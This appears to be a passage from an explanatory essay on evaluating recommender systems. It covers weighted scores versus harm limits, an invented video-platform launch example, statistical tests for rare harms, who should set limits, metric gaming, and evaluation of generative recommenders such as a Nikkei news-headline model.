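Companies often call such a score an overall evaluation criterion. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* why their employer, Spotify, takes a different approach. A good criterion usually requires long research and broad agreement within the company, and staff may struggle to interpret a complicated one.

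The evaluator can instead maximise one target under fixed limits:

choose the option with the highest T for which h₁ ≤ L₁, h₂ ≤ L₂, and so on

T is the target, each h is a harm, and each L is the most of that harm the evaluator will accept. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule never lets a gain, however large, make up for a harm that exceeds its limit.

The most cautious rule rejects an option only if another one beats it on everything:

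reject a if some option b has mᵢ(b) > mᵢ(a) for every measure i

To apply this rule, the evaluator puts a minus sign in front of harms so that higher is always better. People who disagree about the importance of watch time and safety can still agree to reject an option that another clearly beats. But the rule often leaves several options that no other clearly beats, a set economists call the Pareto frontier. Burke and colleagues mention scoring a system by its distance from this frontier, but someone then has to choose how to measure distance across different metrics, which means weighting them again.

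### A release decision

Suppose a video platform tests three alternatives to its current ranking. All the numbers are invented. Users are "heavily exposed" if harmful videos make up more than a fifth of their views. Under the current ranking, 0.1% of users are heavily exposed. Concentration is the HHI of views by creator.

| Option | Watch time | Satisfied survey answers | Concentration | Heavily exposed users | Weighted sum |
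|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New ranking | +2% | +3% | +4% | +20% | 0.40 |
| New ranking with a cap on repetition | +1% | +1% | +2% | +5% | 0.25 |
| Early prototype | +1% | +2% | +6% | +30% | −1.20 |

The weights are 0.4 for watch time, 0.4 for survey answers, −0.15 for concentration and −0.05 for heavily exposed users. The new ranking's score is therefore 0.8 + 1.2 − 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.40. It has the highest score, so the platform launches it.

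Now suppose the platform maximises satisfied survey answers, but allows concentration to rise by no more than 5% and the number of heavily exposed users by no more than 10%. The new ranking fails because it increases the number of heavily exposed users by 20%, and the platform launches the version with the cap. The most cautious rule rejects only the prototype, because the new ranking beats it on all four measures, and leaves the platform to choose among the other three.

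Under these weights, a 1% increase in watch time offsets an 8% increase in the number of heavily exposed users. For a platform with 10 million users who each watch for 50 minutes a day, that would mean accepting 800 more heavily exposed people in return for an extra half-minute of daily viewing per user. Raising the weight on heavy exposure from 0.05 to 0.07 would reduce the new ranking's score to zero.

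Units affect the combined score as much as weights do. The share of heavily exposed users rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, a relative increase of 20% but an absolute increase of only 0.02 percentage points. If an engineer entered 0.02 instead of 20, the penalty would shrink from 1.0 to 0.001.

A fixed limit of 10% would allow a rise of 9.9% but reject one of 10.1%, although the two are practically the same. Small rises can also add up if the limit applies to each update separately, so the platform should set the limit as an absolute level, such as 0.11% of users.

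For severe harms, limits seem better than weights, because the people harmed are rarely the ones who enjoy the extra videos. The platform can then use weights to choose among the options that stay within the limits.

### When the harm is rare

The 20% increase is only an estimate. Suppose the test had 500,000 users in each group, and 500 were heavily exposed under the current ranking and 600 under the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the increase would then run from about 7% to 35%. The 10% limit lies inside this range, so the test doesn't show whether the new ranking breaks it. The sign of the weighted sum is also uncertain, because the sum is negative if the true increase is above 28%.

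The decision therefore depends on the burden of proof. The platform can launch the new ranking if it blocks only rankings that the data show to break the limit, but not if it requires data that rule out a breach. With only 50,000 users in each group, the counts would be 50 and 60, the interval would run from −18% to +75%, and a standard test would find no significant increase. So a company that has to stop only for proven harm can make a launch easier by running a smaller test.

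Schultzberg and colleagues describe a rule under which Spotify accepts a new version only if at least one "success" metric improves and the data rule out a decline beyond a set margin in every guardrail metric. In one of their examples, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are a guardrail in case music merely replaces podcasts. Spotify also checks whether other metrics got worse, such as the number of app crashes, and looks for signs that the experiment itself went wrong.

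This kind of rule requires large tests. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues show that when the platform adds guardrails, it needs more statistical power for each one but not a stricter significance level.

In the invented example, even the version with the cap would fail at first, because its estimated increase of 5% has an interval from −7% to +19%. If the estimate stayed the same, the platform would need about 3.5 million users per group to rule out an increase of more than 10%. A smaller platform could track a milder, more common level of exposure if it has evidence that this level rises and falls with the more severe one.

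### Who should set the weights and limits?

The platform has the data and can correct a bad setting within days, and its product teams usually choose the metrics. But the platform earns money from watch time, while much of the harm falls on other people. Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners had little freedom to consult those people, even when they thought it would be valuable.

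Users know best what they want from a feed. Stray and colleagues discuss proposals for user juries and citizens' assemblies, and they cite a similar approach that worked on a small scale, in which representatives of the groups involved helped design the ranking for a system that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. But a video platform has far more users, and most of them have never experienced the rare harm in question. A jury of users would also leave out creators and people who don't use the platform.

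A regulator can compare several companies and doesn't profit from watch time. It can also hold rivals to the same limit, so that a careful company doesn't lose viewers to a careless one. But the right limit is hard to choose, as with TikTok's runs of similar videos. Stray and colleagues also note that rules about risk consider only harm. A regulator that applied them strictly could block a ranking that does far more good than harm.

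The case for an elected body is strongest when a ranking affects people who don't use the app, because they can vote too. But parliaments are slow, and politicians have an interest in which political news people see. A majority may also care little about a harm that affects one user in a thousand. Stray and colleagues suggest that some rights may need protection from other people's preferences.

It makes sense to divide the job. Parliament could decide which harms need a limit, and a regulator could set the numerical limit and the burden of proof for each type of service. The platform would choose the weights for the remaining measures after consulting users and creators. In the example, the regulator would set the limit on heavy exposure, and the platform would decide how much watch time to give up for lower concentration. This arrangement wouldn't suit limits on political viewpoints, because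 the government would be influencing news coverage of itself.

### Gaming the new metrics

Under Goodhart's law, a metric becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Stray and colleagues compare this to teachers who teach to the test. Replacing watch time with a broader set of measures doesn't remove the problem, because people can game those too.

Suppose a teenager sees 22 harmful videos out of 100, which makes her heavily exposed. If the platform adds 11 harmless videos to her feed, the harmful share falls to 19.8% and she no longer counts as heavily exposed, although she has seen the same 22 harmful videos. A creator with 20% of all views can halve their contribution to the HHI, from 0.04 to 0.02, by splitting the channel into two equal ones. A musician could improve the audience-building score by releasing very short songs, which more people will play to the end.

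If engineers try a hundred versions of a ranking and keep the one with the best score, they will tend to pick one that exploits flaws in the metric, even if nobody intends it.

Some of these tricks are easy to catch with a second measure. Counting harmful videos as well as their share would expose the filler, and grouping channels by owner would expose the split. A platform can also keep one measure out of its launch decisions and use it only as a check, for example by having people review a random sample of feeds. If the official metric improves but the reviewers see no change, the metric has probably stopped working. Stray and colleagues recommend watching for such gaps continually, and discuss public change logs that would record the purpose of each change and the data the company had at the time.

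Secrecy also helps, but it keeps information from creators. Burke and colleagues note that creators can use information about the ranking to manipulate it, and they consider it an open question how to inform creators without enabling this. A platform could still publish a metric's definition and keep only its samples secret, just as the Commission could keep its test accounts secret.

### Recommenders that generate answers

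Some newer systems write their recommendations instead of ranking items from a fixed list. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to evaluate them. The evaluator specifies what to evaluate, why, how, with which metrics, at which stage of the system and for whom. The main goals are for answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless.

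Many of the older measures still apply, with some changes:

| Measure | What changes |
|---|---|
| Ranking quality, such as NDCG | It still works for the recommended items, but not for the text around them |
| Diversity of a list | It works if an answer names several items |
| Coverage and concentration | The evaluator has to collect many answers and match the names in them to real items |
| Prevalence of harmful content | It has to include what the system writes as well as what it recommends |
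| Time spent | A good answer may end the visit sooner |

Evaluators also need new measures because a system can invent a hotel, misstate a price, or recommend a horror film to someone who said earlier in the conversation that they hate horror. It can also persuade people to choose something they would otherwise have ignored. Human reviewers are expensive, so evaluators often use another language model to judge the answers, but Deldjoo and colleagues warn that a judge from the same model family as the system may favour its output.

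Their proposal includes no experiments, but a hypothetical example shows how the goals can conflict. A user asks for an affordable, eco-friendly destination in Europe for under $500:

| Answer | Helpful | Truthful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| London for $300, with no explanation | Yes | Can't tell | Yes |
| Copenhagen for $800, with an accurate explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin for $450, with a disparaging remark about "third-world cities" | Yes | Yes | No |

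Deldjoo and colleagues don't say which answer is best. Limits on all three goals would exclude Copenhagen and Berlin, and London would pass only if the evaluator treats a missing explanation as truthful. A system could then improve its result by giving fewer explanations. A single score would hide these differences. *HELM* (2026), another framework for recommenders based on language models, makes a similar point about systems that identify what people want but explain their recommendations misleadingly.

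*Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (Ishihara, 2026) applied several of the older measures to a real case. Ishihara trained a language model on about 20 million browsing sessions from Nikkei Online, a Japanese news service, to write the headline a reader would open next. The headlines that readers most often opened next included 101,026 different titles, while the model produced only 20,689, and entropy fell from 9.15 to 7.17.

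A measure based on the Gini coefficient barely changed, from 0.900 to 0.907. It probably left out the headlines that the model never produced. Counting 101,026 headlines in both cases, with zeros for the missing ones, would raise the model's figure to about 0.98.

The model also produced one partly garbled headline 25,840 times. A simple count of different titles would include it, so an evaluator should check that each item exists before measuring coverage.

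Ishihara then trained a second model on data in which each headline was the one to predict at most once. The number of different headlines it produced nearly doubled, to 39,479. Judged by coverage alone, the second model would have looked like the better recommender, even though its headlines were more alike in meaning and the number of exactly correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. Removing the repeats may not have caused all of these changes, because the second model had only about a hundredth of the training data.

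Retraining can further narrow what these systems recommend. In simulations with artificial users, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) found that larger models kept a wider range of content available over repeated rounds, but that the feedback loop could still concentrate what users saw. An evaluator would therefore need to measure coverage and concentration again after each retraining, as with an ordinary recommender.
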